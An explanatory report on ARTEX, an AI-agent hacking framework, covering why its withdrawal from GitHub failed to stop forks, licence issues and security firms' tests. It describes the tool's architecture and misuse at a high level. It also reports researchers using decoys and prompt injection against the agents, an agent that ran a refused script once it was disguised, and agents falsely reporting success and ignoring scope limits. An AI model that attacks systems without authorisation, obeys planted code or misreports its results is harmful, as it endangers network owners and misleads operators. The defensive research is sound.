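# Why removing ARTEX from GitHub did not stop its spread

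## What ARTEX is and how it left GitHub

ARTEX is an open-source program that lets AI agents do much of the work of breaking into a computer network. A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and described it as a tool for security professionals who test systems with the owner's permission. Within weeks criminals were using it, and Microsoft says a hacking group aligned with the Chinese state was too. Autumn-27 removed the code from GitHub on 8 October 2026, but other people had already copied it. Most of the ARTEX installations that researchers have since counted on the open internet appeared after the removal.

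### How the program works

ARTEX is ordinary software written in the programming language Go, not an AI trained to hack, though news stories tend to call it an "AI hacking tool". For its intelligence it depends on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The operator (whoever runs a given installation, attacker or not) chooses the model. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a public warning from November, lists models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the options. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compares the model to an engine and a program like ARTEX to the rest of the car.

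The software around a language model lets it act. Someone who asks a chatbot about a network gets text back and has to do everything else by hand. An agent runs the model in a loop. The model picks an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. Security analysts at Google had already described the more advanced attackers moving from simple prompting to agents, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) called such programs agentic offensive frameworks. ARTEX is one of several, and PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike AI do broadly the same job.

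*ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by Cisco Talos, the threat research arm of the network company Cisco, describes how ARTEX works. An operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective in everyday language, and has relatively little to do after that. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks. Worker agents claim the tasks, carry them out with security tools and report back. ARTEX records the machines, weaknesses and progress so far in a shared graph, a set of linked records that later tasks can build on.

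The tools themselves are mostly old. Cisco Talos found that frameworks of this kind rely on free programs such as nmap, which maps the machines and services on a network, and nuclei, which checks them for known weaknesses. Meyers told ABC News that these systems do what human hackers do, faster and against more targets, but have not found new types of vulnerability. The FBI knows of intrusions that went from first targeting to privileged access, meaning administrator-level control, in under three hours. But the agents are unreliable. According to *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026), researchers at the security firm Check Point examined ARTEX control panels and found agents that ran large attacks for a few hundred dollars with little human input. These agents still failed, and sometimes reported successes that had not happened.

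An operator follows all this through a console, a web page that serves as the control panel. The console is included in ARTEX, so everyone who installs the program gets one and has to host it on their own server. If the operator leaves the page open to the whole internet, researchers call it an exposed console, and companies that scan the internet can find and count it. According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), the victim's machines hold no copy of ARTEX because the framework runs on the attacker's side.

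Poireault describes ARTEX as a command-and-control platform, a term that usually refers to software for controlling machines an attacker has already broken into. Cisco Talos is more careful, noting that ARTEX does not come with a traditional command-and-control system, although an operator can attach one. Talos analysts often found such systems running alongside ARTEX.

A working ARTEX installation needs the operator's server and access to a language model, but not the GitHub page the code came from. Removing that page could make ARTEX harder to get for people who did not already have it, and could cut everyone off from the author's later improvements. It could not shut down installations that were already running.

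### A tool for testers and attackers alike

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with the owner's consent to find its weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. Companies routinely pay for it. Testers and criminals follow many of the same steps, but testers have permission, which the software can't reliably check. Security people call such software "dual-use" because the same program can serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one.

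The FBI reports that the developer, Autumn-27, described ARTEX as a tool for authorised testing within defined scopes, meaning against systems that the tester and client have agreed on beforehand. Cisco Talos likewise writes that ARTEX was designed for authorised testing, and adds that reports of criminal and targeted intrusions followed within weeks of its release. Autumn-27 also maintains ScopeSentry, a program that finds an organisation's internet-facing systems and scans them for vulnerabilities. Poireault notes that the scanning company Censys lists ScopeSentry as a sign of a threat.

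ARTEX was more worrying than an ordinary scanner because it supplied skill that its users lacked. Meyers argued to ABC News that a few years ago plenty of people wanted to break into systems but didn't have the ability, and that with these frameworks the intent is enough. In the same article, Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian said that even a grandmother without a laptop could use it. Meyers added that she would need Mandarin, since the original interface was in Chinese, though other developers later published versions in other languages. Both men work for companies that sell protection against attacks, so their claims may be partly salesmanship, but the FBI makes the same point about people with minimal technical expertise.

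Attackers and security testers both use ARTEX, so Autumn-27 could not take it away from attackers alone. Installation counts also mix the two groups. The Hacker News acknowledges that many of the exposed consoles belong to researchers and red teams, the staff or contractors who play the attacker in exercises.

### From publication to withdrawal

GitHub stores code in repositories, which are online folders that hold a project's files and the full history of changes to them. Anyone who can see a public repository can clone it, which puts a complete copy, including the history, on their own machine. They can also fork it, which creates a copy under their own GitHub account that they can change and publish. The licence allowed both for ARTEX, because Autumn-27 had published it under AGPL-3.0, an open-source licence that lets people copy, change and redistribute code on set conditions.

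The ARTEX repository appeared on GitHub on 26 July 2026. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives the month as August, but the FBI, Cisco Talos and Poireault all give July. July also fits better with the FBI's estimate that the project gathered 1,500 to 2,000 stars within ten weeks, since ten weeks from 26 July ends on 4 October, just before the repository disappeared. GitHub users star a project to bookmark it or show approval, so the count doesn't show how many of them ran the code.

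The FBI dates malicious campaigns using ARTEX to "at least August 2026", so attackers were using it within about five weeks of its publication. That date comes from a warning issued on 13 November and reflects what investigators had worked out by then. It is not evidence that Autumn-27, or anyone outside the attacks, knew of the misuse in August.

ARTEX drew public attention on 7 October, when CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) places the attacks between late September and early October. By 8 October the security trade press had also covered them. Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reported that the attacker had used ARTEX and Claude to help take data from financial firms.

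On 8 October, about a day after CrowdStrike's report, Autumn-27 posted a statement on GitHub and made the repository unavailable. The FBI and The Hacker News both give that date for the removal, though Greig writes that the developer "eventually" removed it. CrowdStrike's report may have prompted the removal, which the FBI describes as following reports of abuse. In the part of the statement quoted in Cox (2026), *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, the developer mentions only recent misuse that had come to their attention.

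The usual account seems wrong about when ARTEX was tied to state-aligned attacks. The Hacker News writes that security vendors had already linked it to "state-aligned intrusions" by 8 October. CrowdStrike had not identified its attacker, but believed with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money. The state-aligned case in Poireault's chronology comes from Microsoft, which blamed a group it calls Storm-0940 for compromising customers of the software company ConnectWise. Microsoft made that link later in October. The public case against ARTEX was therefore much weaker when Autumn-27 withdrew it than it became within the month.

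### What the developer said

According to Cox, Autumn-27 denied any association with the attacks in the statement and wrote that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent". The developer also said they would move ARTEX to a closed-source model and stop updating it.

The denial is the hardest part for outsiders to check. Publishing a dual-use tool does not make its author a party to what others do with it. The quick withdrawal is consistent with a developer who wanted no part in that use, but also with one who was worried about the police. Greig cites a Wall Street Journal report that identifies the person behind the pseudonym as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, which fits the ScopeSentry work but does not establish a motive.

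In a closed-source project, the author keeps the code private and distributes, at most, the finished program. ARTEX's move to closed source covers code its author writes from then on, but doesn't affect published code that other people have already saved. Poireault and The Hacker News both class the commercial version of ARTEX in circulation as a fork, although it could be mistaken for the closed-source successor.

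For people who already had a copy, the promise to end updates probably mattered more. Their software would slowly become outdated as models and tools changed and bugs turned up, unless somebody else maintained it. Anybody competent could do so, because the code was open and the licence allowed changes.

None of the four parts is a plan to stop the copies. The Hacker News writes that pulling the code "was supposed to slow it down", and perhaps Autumn-27 did hope for that. But the statement in Cox's account reads more like an attempt to step away, with Autumn-27 denying involvement, withholding approval and ending work on the project. If that was the purpose, the withdrawal may have done everything Autumn-27 wanted, but it did not keep ARTEX away from attackers, which is what matters to everyone else.

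### Withdrawal and takedown

ARTEX's developer, Autumn-27, took the tool off GitHub, according to Cox at 404 Media. Poireault, in Infosecurity Magazine, likewise writes that it was "taken down by its creator", and the FBI and Greig also attribute the removal to the developer. The Hacker News headline says that ARTEX "was taken down", which readers will probably take to mean that GitHub removed it, but the article opens with the developer pulling the project.

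These five sources are hardly independent, since most of them probably rely on the developer's statement, and a developer whom GitHub had banned might well prefer to claim they had left voluntarily. Two other facts make a ban unlikely. On 23 November, more than six weeks after the removal, Cox could still quote the statement from Autumn-27's GitHub page, so GitHub had not closed the account. And an English translation of ARTEX, which appeared on GitHub the day the original vanished, was still gathering forks there in late November, according to The Hacker News. If GitHub had decided to ban the code, it would have had little reason to leave the most visible copy up. There is no good reason to doubt that the developer removed ARTEX, though the method is slightly unclear. The FBI writes in one place that the developer "removed" the repository and in another that the developer made it "unavailable",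 which a GitHub user can do either by deleting a repository or by setting it to private.

ARTEX's own developer removed it from GitHub, which this section calls a withdrawal. A takedown is removal by the platform that hosts the code, either on its own initiative or because someone demands it, for instance through a DMCA notice, a copyright complaint under US law.

A developer can remove less than GitHub can. Autumn-27 controlled one account and could not delete forks under other people's accounts or clones on private machines. GitHub can disable any repository on its own site, including forks and translations, but it has no more power than Autumn-27 over private machines or other websites that host code. Saying that ARTEX was taken down and spread anyway suggests that GitHub tried to stop it and failed. In fact, the developer closed one page, so the spread that followed tells us little about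 how a determined effort by GitHub would have gone.

It is hard to tell whether the withdrawal even slowed ARTEX's spread. The Hacker News reports that researchers found 8,427 exposed consoles between 1 June and 24 November, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after the withdrawal. The article says the "opposite" of a slowdown happened, which is true of the weeks that followed. But CrowdStrike had put ARTEX in the news a day before the withdrawal, so any change after 8 October followed both events, and the publicity alone could have sent thousands of people looking for a copy. The removal may have held some of them back or drawn in more, so these counts don't show what effect it had.

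## What the repository record and the licence show

By the time Autumn-27 closed the ARTEX page, other people had complete copies of the code. GitHub kept hosting many of those copies, and the licence allowed anyone who had one to keep publishing it.

### What a clone contains

GitHub runs on Git, a program for tracking changes to code. Developers save their work as commits. Each commit is a snapshot of the whole project that also records the date, the author and the commit before it, and the linked commits make up the project's history. Many older systems kept that history on one central server and gave each programmer only the current files, but Git gives every programmer the full history. Scott Chacon and Ben Straub write in the handbook *Pro Git* (2014) that "every clone is really a full backup of all the data".

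Someone who cloned ARTEX on 1 October had everything Autumn-27 had published in the repository up to that day. They could upload the whole project to a new repository, on GitHub or elsewhere, without the original. A clone receives changes from the original only when its holder requests them, so Autumn-27 could not delete the copies on other people's machines.

Git labels each commit with a fingerprint calculated from the commit's contents and the previous commit's fingerprint. Changing a line of old code therefore changes that commit's fingerprint and every later one. Anyone who knows a fingerprint from the original project can use it to check whether a copy is identical up to that commit. This matters for a hacking tool because people who redistribute such tools sometimes add malware, and a withdrawn program might lose much of its appeal if nobody could tell a clean copy from an altered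 one.

GitHub visitors can clone a repository with its full history or download only the current files. Either copy runs equally well.

The withdrawal did destroy some things that Git does not store. GitHub warns owners that deleting a repository permanently deletes the files attached to its releases, where developers usually put ready-made builds. Making a public repository private erases its stars. Users who relied on the original page for finished builds or help with bugs would have had to look elsewhere. Nobody can now check the original page for its star and fork counts, and the published figures differ widely.

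### What GitHub does with the forks

Forks sit on GitHub's own servers. Deleting a private repository also deletes its private forks, according to GitHub's documentation on what happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility.

Deleting a public repository does not delete its public forks. GitHub makes one of them the new root of the fork network, the family of repositories that descend from the original. If the owner makes the repository private instead, GitHub moves the public forks into a separate network and picks one to head it. The public forks therefore stay up whether Autumn-27 deleted the repository or made it private.

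The rule protects people who fork a project, who may have put months of work into their copies. Without it, one developer's change of mind could wipe out the work of thousands of strangers. But it also means that GitHub gives the author of a public project no built-in way to recall it. Autumn-27 could have written to each fork's owner and asked them to delete it. Getting GitHub to act would have taken a complaint, such as a DMCA notice, which can cover a whole fork network.

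A fork can also keep commits available that its owner never copied. GitHub stores the commits of a fork network together, and according to its documentation, commits from one repository can stay reachable through others in the network after the first is gone. A fork made in August and never updated would lack whatever Autumn-27 added in September, but some of those late changes to ARTEX may still have outlived the original, even if no fork's owner had copied them.

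### Copies outside the fork network

The FBI's alert of 13 November gives the broadest official account of where ARTEX went. It lists forks, localised versions, and archived copies and mirrors (duplicates kept on another site or account) on code-sharing platforms. The FBI identifies none of them, presumably to avoid directing attackers to them. Ten days later, Cox (2026) reported in *I’m not going to remove the repository* that several people he had spoken to were still distributing the tool on GitHub.

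The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) describes three security research teams that published work on ARTEX in late November. NebuSec, a San Francisco company, ran what it called unmodified copies against decoy websites. Baldur Security, a Danish consultancy, also ran the program, and Café Security Research reviewed the source code without running anything. The article does not trace where the teams got their copies, and some may have cloned the repository before October. Still, seven weeks after the withdrawal, people unconnected to the project had both a working program and the readable source needed to change it.

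Other kinds of copy are likely, but the published reports on ARTEX do not document them individually:

- Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, routinely collects public repositories from GitHub. It may have collected ARTEX during the ten weeks the repository was up.
- The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves web pages. It is more likely to hold the project's front page than a usable set of files.
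- Google runs a cache for packages in Go, the language of ARTEX, and its documentation explains that a package can stay in the cache after its author deletes the repository. The cache would hold ARTEX only if somebody had requested the program through it.
- Registries of container images, which are programs packed together with everything they need to run, may hold finished builds that users uploaded.

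The FBI's "archived copies" could refer to any of these or to something else. They probably contributed little to the spread that followed, since anyone could find ARTEX on GitHub with a search engine. They would matter more if GitHub removed every fork, because each archive has its own managers and rules, and someone would have to persuade each one separately to remove its copy.

### What the licence permits

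Under copyright, normally only the author may publish code, even if anyone can read it online, so the holders of these copies would need permission to publish them. GitHub's terms of service let other users view and fork a public repository within GitHub, but anything beyond that requires a licence. Autumn-27 had granted one, the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL-3.0), a standard licence that the Free Software Foundation published in 2007.

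Section 2 of AGPL-3.0 grants rights for as long as the copyright lasts and makes them "irrevocable provided the stated conditions are met". Lawyers disagree about whether a developer can cancel an open-source licence that has no such clause, and few courts have had to decide. AGPL-3.0 has the clause, so Autumn-27 would have had very little basis for cancelling ARTEX's licence.

Under section 10 of the licence, anyone who receives a copy automatically receives a licence from the original author, no matter who supplied the copy. For example, someone who downloaded a properly licensed fork on 24 November would have a licence from Autumn-27 for the parts Autumn-27 wrote, even though Autumn-27 had by then publicly disowned the attacks and ended the project.

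The developer described ARTEX as a tool for authorised testing, but the licence does not limit it to that use. AGPL-3.0 affirms users' unlimited permission to run the unmodified program and bars anyone who passes the code on from further restricting the rights it grants. An attacker who uses ARTEX to rob a bank breaks criminal law in most of the world but does not breach the licence.

Autumn-27 could have chosen a licence that forbids unauthorised intrusion. ARTEX would then not have been open source in the usual sense, since the Open Source Initiative's definition rules out restrictions on what people use a program for. The licence would have given the developer a copyright claim against users who broke the rule, but it probably would not have deterred a criminal already prepared to break into a bank.

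Going closed source changes none of this. A copyright holder can release the next version under new terms or keep it private, and Autumn-27 was free to do that with code they wrote themselves. If outsiders had contributed code under AGPL-3.0, the developer would need their agreement before closing those parts. Either way, the versions made public before 8 October stay under the old licence. Anyone who cloned the last public version can use it to build a competitor to the closed one.

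### A fork that follows the licence and one that does not

A translation is a modified version under AGPL-3.0, which would allow a programmer who forked ARTEX in September and translated its menus to publish the result on certain conditions. They would have to keep the copyright notices, include the licence, state prominently that they changed the program and when, and release the whole modified work under AGPL-3.0 with its source. They could charge for it.

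If the programmer does all this, Autumn-27 has almost no grounds for a copyright complaint. A DMCA notice must state that the sender believes in good faith that the copyright owner has not authorised the use. Autumn-27 authorised it in the licence, and US law makes anyone who knowingly misrepresents this liable for damages. If the developer had any rights in the name ARTEX, trade mark law might force the programmer to rename the fork, which takes minutes.

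A seller who compiles ARTEX into a finished program, adds a few features, and sells it without offering the source code breaches the licence. The licence allows selling, but Section 6 requires anyone who distributes the compiled program to supply the matching source or a valid way of getting it. Under Section 8, the breach automatically ends the seller's rights, so every further copy they sell infringes copyright. Autumn-27 could then truthfully send a DMCA notice to whatever site hosts the product, or sue.

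That claim is real but would do little against attackers. Section 8 also permanently restores the licence to a first-time violator who fixes the violation within 30 days of the copyright holder's notice, and the natural fix is to publish the missing source. Successful enforcement could therefore make more ARTEX code public. The seller's customers are safer still, because anyone who received a copy from the seller under the licence keeps their rights even if the seller loses theirs.

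Autumn-27 would also have to want to enforce it. A DMCA notice requires a signature and contact details, which a developer who uses a pseudonym and whose program is the subject of an FBI alert may not want to give. The FBI and the banks cannot send the notice instead, because the right belongs to the copyright owner. Whether Autumn-27 has such a claim against the sellers of ARTEX PRO, the commercial version, depends on what buyers receive with the program.

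Section 13 of AGPL-3.0 adds a requirement that the GPL lacks. Anyone who modifies the program and lets other people use it over a network must offer those users the source. This would apply to a business that rents out access to a modified ARTEX console, but not to an attacker who runs a private copy for their own use. The withdrawal was least able to affect that kind of private use.

### The English translation

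Whoever put the English translation on GitHub on 8 October must already have had the code. They may have started work before Autumn-27 decided anything, although current language models can translate a set of menus within a day. The translation made ARTEX usable by many more people on the same day it lost its official repository.

The translation then became far more popular than the original seems to have been. By 24 November it had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars, according to figures from the security company Intezer reported by The Hacker News. If both that star count and the FBI's estimate of at most 2,000 stars for the original are right, the translation collected at least nine times as many stars in less time.

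The growth was uneven. The translation gained 6,900 forks in the 47 days from 8 October to 24 November, an average of about 147 a day. On 20 November it was gaining one about every two minutes, according to The Hacker News. That is a rate of 720 a day, roughly five times the average, so much of the forking probably happened in the second half of November. The FBI's alert on 13 November may have advertised the tool to people who had never heard of it, but ARTEX was in the news for several reasons that month, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell which of them led to the forking.

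### What forks and stars can measure

The fork count could overstate or understate how many people used ARTEX. Forking a project takes one click and doesn't require installing it. Some people fork a project to change it, and others to keep a copy in case the original disappears, as ARTEX already had once. An operator can also clone the code and run it without making a fork.

The scans of exposed consoles provide a rough check on the fork count. The Hacker News reports that among consoles whose page title the researchers could read, 19% were in English and 80% in Chinese. If that share holds for all 8,427 consoles in the count, about 1,600 were in English, while the English translation had 6,900 forks. Even if every English console came from a different fork, more than three-quarters of the forks would have no visible console. Some of those forks may have consoles behind firewalls, where scanners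 can't see them.

The same figures suggest that most operators did not get ARTEX from the translation. Only 831 of the 8,427 consoles appeared before the withdrawal. Even if all 831 were in Chinese, close to four-fifths of the later consoles would also have to be in Chinese for the overall share to reach 80%. Those consoles presumably ran the original code or Chinese-language forks of it. The Hacker News cautions that a console's language is that of the build and may not be the operator's own, but the build is what matters for tracing copies. If GitHub had taken down only the English translation, it would have removed the most visible copy of ARTEX and probably left the main source in place.

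Scripts may have created some of the forks. *Over 100,000 Infected Repos Found on GitHub* (2024), by the security company Apiiro, describes a campaign in which attackers copied existing projects, added malware, uploaded them under the same names and used software to fork each one thousands of times. GitHub deleted most of those forks quickly, but the case shows how easy it is to produce them in bulk. A script could easily create a new fork every two minutes, but people could also plausibly have forked a free hacking tool at that rate when the FBI had just warned the world about it. Checking the age and activity of the accounts would help distinguish automated forks from those made by people, but the published totals do not include that breakdown.

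Stars are easier to fake, and people sell them. *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024), by Hao He and colleagues, searched GitHub's activity records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that did almost nothing except star a project, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time. It found that the trade had surged in 2024. Many of the projects with suspected fake stars were short-lived repositories that spread malware, and AI projects were prominent among the rest. A sudden burst of stars on an AI hacking tool therefore justifies some suspicion. But there is no published evidence that anyone bought stars for the translation, and the program's press coverage was probably enough to attract real ones.

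### How many forks the original had

The only specific figure for how far the code had spread before Autumn-27 acted comes from Wiz, a cloud security company that wrote about ARTEX on 22 October. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) draws on that research and reports that the code had more than 12,000 forks by 8 October. The technology site Digital Matters gives the same number in *What Is ARTEX? The Pentest Agent Framework Now Used in Real Intrusions* (2026). Both took it from Wiz, so they count as one source, though their agreement makes it unlikely that either miscopied it.

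The figure of 12,000 forks is hard to reconcile with the FBI's estimate of at most 2,000 stars, because the original would then have had at least six forks for every star. Popular projects on GitHub usually have several times as many stars as forks, and the English translation had 2.7 stars for every fork.

A late rush to save copies could in principle explain this, because the FBI's estimate stops a few days before the withdrawal and would miss forks made in the last day, after CrowdStrike's report. But 12,000 forks in a day would be more than sixteen times the pace that the translation reached on 20 November, when ARTEX was far better known. Interest in China is another possible explanation. According to IntelFusions, Wiz found that ARTEX had won a contest for AI attack tools run by the Chinese technology company Baidu in September. That might explain why the project was popular, but popularity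 should have brought in stars as well as forks.

Wiz itself later published a much lower figure, when McCarthy and Ramati (2026) wrote in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* on 23 November that ARTEX "has hundreds of forks". This can't be right either as a total for every copy on GitHub, because the translation alone had thousands of forks by then. They may have counted only forks that somebody had altered, or only those that descended from the original repository. The second explanation fits the figure, because if the original had as many forks per star as the translation, its 1,500 to 2,000 stars would mean about 560 to 750 forks.

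That calculation uses an estimated star count and a ratio taken from elsewhere, so it is only a sanity check. It still makes several hundred forks a better guess than 12,000, which may be an error or may count something other than forks of the one repository. GitHub's rule for deleted repositories also supports the lower figure. If there had been 12,000 public forks on 8 October, they would have stayed online in a single fork network under a new root, almost twice the size of the translation's network on 24 November. Yet the translation is the one that stands out in Intezer's figures, as The Hacker News reports them.

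The number of forks that existed on 8 October affects the explanation of why the removal failed. If there were 12,000, Autumn-27 acted after most of the public copying was over, and an earlier withdrawal might have prevented much of it. If there were only several hundred, which fits the evidence better, most of the public copying came later, from versions that other people had put up or kept up on GitHub. An earlier withdrawal would then have helped only if it had come before anyone willing to republish the code had copied it, and attackers were already using ARTEX in August.

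## What examination of the copies found

Fork counts show roughly how many copies of ARTEX exist, but not whether they work or are safe to run. By early December 2026, several security companies had taken copies apart or run them against test systems, and found that they worked well as attack tools but were also risky for the people running them. Autumn-27 has said that ARTEX will go closed source, so nobody is clearly responsible for fixing the public copies.

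### The versions in circulation

ReversingLabs, a company that analyses software for hidden threats, examined the largest sample, which The Hacker News reported as 184 operator builds from 11 forks. A build is a version of a program compiled from source code into a file that a computer can run.

Some versions differ mainly in language. Besides the Chinese original and the English translation, there is a Korean version, which accounts for about 1% of the exposed consoles with a readable title. The Hacker News describes two others, ScopeWeaver and ARTEX-Pro, as renamed forks. ScopeWeaver's name resembles that of ScopeSentry, the other program that Autumn-27 maintains, but that is not evidence that the same person made both.

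ARTEX-Pro is probably the commercial version that Poireault calls ARTEX PRO, though The Hacker News doesn't mention anyone selling it. A paid version would matter more than another free copy, because its seller would have a reason to keep improving the program to retain customers.

The forks still have a lot in common. The Hacker News writes that every build, renamed or not, has the same favicon, the small icon a browser shows in a tab. Scanning companies use this icon to find ARTEX consoles, so a criminal would have good reason to replace it, and a programmer can do that in minutes. Fork owners who haven't done so may not have changed much else. But "every build" is probably too strong, because researchers who search by icon will miss any fork whose owner has replaced it. Their counts are therefore most likely to omit the most heavily altered versions.

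ReversingLabs also reported that the agents changed the browser identification they sent with each burst of password guesses, and that when defenders blocked their internet addresses, they switched to new ones within minutes. The Hacker News concludes that lists of known ARTEX addresses and files go out of date quickly, while the behaviour carries over from one fork to the next.

The agents' behaviour depends on both the fork's code and the language model that picks their actions. Builds from different forks can act alike if they use the same model. Identical builds can also act differently if their operators connect different models, so comparing the files will miss some of the differences between installations.

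The sample can't show how common each fork is. It averages about 17 builds per fork, but the number of builds doesn't measure the number of installations. A thousand people can run the same file, which counts as one build, while a programmer who recompiles after every small change can produce dozens that nobody else uses. The mix of forks also depends on how a company collects its files. A collection taken from attackers' servers would favour the forks that criminals prefer, while files sent in by customers for checking would favour the forks that defenders had already noticed.

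Eleven forks are a tiny fraction of the thousands on GitHub, although most of those are probably unchanged copies. They still show that ARTEX no longer depends on any single successor.

### Whether anyone is developing the forks

Autumn-27's promise to stop updating the public code could hurt attackers in time, but only if no other programmers have taken over the work.

There is little public evidence that the copies have become better at breaking into networks. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, published on 18 November by a company that sells decoys for catching intruders, calls ARTEX "a moving target", but bases this on the circulation of forks, which the company expects to lead to further change. The ReversingLabs sample is slightly better evidence, because several builds of one fork could be successive releases. They could also be the same code compiled for different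 operating systems, or by different operators. The translations and new names show that people are editing ARTEX, but changes such as a Korean menu don't make it more effective against networks.

The forks' commit histories would be much more informative, because commits after 8 October that add abilities or fix faults would show which forks were being developed and not just copied.

Attackers may not need to develop the tool much yet. Tracebit gave agents from one ARTEX fork limited access to a replica of a company's account on Amazon's cloud service, where they could try to gain higher privileges or reach protected data. Without decoys, the agents achieved a confirmed objective in 58 of 60 runs. Tracebit had built routes to those objectives into the replica, so this is not a success rate for real attacks. It didn't run the original ARTEX for this baseline, so the result can't show whether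 the fork is better or worse. The result does show that a copy held by someone else was working well almost six weeks after the withdrawal.

ARTEX can also stay fairly current without a maintainer, because much of its ability comes from software that Autumn-27 did not write. In *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, Joensen (2026) connected a copy to the model GLM-5.3 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. As long as such connections keep working, an operator can connect a new model to an old copy of ARTEX. Other developers still update the scanning tools that the agents use, such as nmap and nuclei.

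The choice of model seems to matter a great deal. When Tracebit added traps to its replica, the same fork reached an objective in five of nine runs with GLM-5.3 and in none of ten with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The samples are small, and the test measured how well the agents coped with traps rather than their general skill. But both models ran the same fork, so differences in ARTEX's code can't explain the gap. An attacker with an old copy might gain more from a better model than from a year of updates to ARTEX.

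The end of updates does hurt users, because ARTEX appears to be unfinished and is likely to need fixes. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports that the security company NebuSec tested version 0.3.15, and programmers usually give a program a number below 1.0 while they still consider it unfinished. If the number is Autumn-27's own, the developer had probably put out many releases in the ten weeks the project was public, and users have lost that steady supply of fixes.

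Copies of ARTEX were still not hard to get. The files in Joensen's installation are all dated within about 40 minutes of each other on the evening of 25 November, seven weeks after the official page had gone. File dates are not a perfect record, but these suggest that a competent person could set up ARTEX in under an hour.

### The backdoored Docker image

People can also get ARTEX as a Docker image, a package that lets a user start the software with a command or two instead of installing each part separately. Developers share these images through online registries, and the best known, Docker Hub, is independent of GitHub. Removing a repository from GitHub does not affect images that people have already uploaded elsewhere.

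At least one Docker image for ARTEX contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a system for whoever planted it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) links to an earlier report about the image on the same site, also from November.

Anyone who started such an image would be at risk, whether they were a criminal, a researcher or an authorised tester. People who had never heard of ARTEX might be at risk too. The framework records the weaknesses its agents find, so whoever controlled the backdoor might be able to read a list of security holes in the systems of a tester's client. They might also be able to read any data that a criminal had stolen from victims and kept on the same server.

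A careful user could avoid tampered source code more easily than a tampered image, because Git's fingerprints can expose changes to the source. Users can't check a finished image for tampering unless the developer has signed it or other people can rebuild it and get an identical result. While the original repository was up, users at least had an obvious place to get the program, but now they have to decide which stranger's copy to trust.

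ThreatBook, the Chinese security company that owns CyberStrikeAI, gave a similar warning when it removed that framework from GitHub in November. It told users who came across forks to "question their safety and reliability". ThreatBook had an interest in discouraging people from using the copies, but the advice applies equally to ARTEX.

The withdrawal probably made users easier to fool, but someone might have planted the backdoor in the image anyway. The campaign that Apiiro described in 2024 relied on infected copies of existing projects, so criminals don't need an original to disappear before they imitate it. ARTEX was also far better known in November than in September, so an infected copy would attract more users. We can't estimate from one infected image what share of the copies in circulation have been tampered with.

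### Flaws that expose operators

Even a clean copy of ARTEX can put its operator at risk. The three security teams that published work on ARTEX in late November all concluded that a system it attacks can run its own code inside the attacker's installation. NebuSec and Baldur Security, where Joensen works, each demonstrated this in a lab. They used different tricks and different models, and published on the same day without citing each other, according to The Hacker News. Café Security Research reached the same conclusion from the source code alone. Because the teams reached this conclusion independently, the problem is very unlikely to be specific to one team's setup.

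NebuSec built seven decoys. With the first six, NebuSec's code ran inside the ARTEX container in 33 of 36 runs, once within 27 seconds. The company added the seventh later, and it worked in all eight runs.

These figures don't predict how often the same thing would happen to real attackers, because NebuSec chose the scenarios itself and gave its two model setups different tasks. The agents also resisted two cruder kinds of attack. NebuSec planted eight sets of direct instructions, a technique known as prompt injection, and the agents downloaded seven but didn't obey any of them. Another 17 probes tried to slip commands into the data that ARTEX handles, and these failed too. The decoys that succeeded hid the code in what looked like routine work.

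Baldur's evidence is narrower because it comes from one documented run with one model. The agent at first classified the planted script as unsafe and refused to run it, but ran it after Joensen disguised it as part of an ordinary technical problem. A more cautious model might have refused for longer. That would lower the risk but not remove the weakness in ARTEX, which is what an intruder can reach once the code runs.

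An intruder can reach nearly everything in the installation. Joensen found that ARTEX keeps its agents, its control panel and the operator's secrets in the same container. From there, Joensen could have shut down the panel, copied out data, read the secrets and forged logins to the console. NebuSec's code ran as root, with full administrator rights inside the container. Baldur didn't confirm that it had the same access. Neither team showed a way to get from the container into the underlying server.

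Café's review found that the engine running ARTEX's agents includes a step for approving actions, but ARTEX skips it for every agent. The review also found that ARTEX applies its limits on which systems the operator may attack only to its own records, not to the commands its agents run.

Autumn-27 had described ARTEX as a tool for authorised testing within defined scopes, so its failure to stay within scope is a serious problem for its supposed users. During Baldur's tests, ARTEX quickly began considering companies that resembled the target but had nothing to do with it, and Joensen even got the program to attack itself. A tester whose software enters a network without permission may be breaking the law. Joensen calls ARTEX "extremely immature" for professional work and points out that criminals don't have this problem because they have no agreed limits to respect.

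### Who can fix the copies

Anyone with the source code can repair these flaws, and the licence lets them publish the result. They would have to separate the agents from the control panel and the secrets, and make the scope limits apply to the agents' commands. This is more than a quick fix, but it is well within a competent programmer's ability. Joensen says Strix, another open-source project, already isolates its agents properly.

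Operators can also reduce the danger without waiting for a new version. David recommends giving each task a disposable, isolated environment that holds no secrets and has restricted network access. Professional testers are likely to do this, but the beginners ARTEX attracts may not know they need to.

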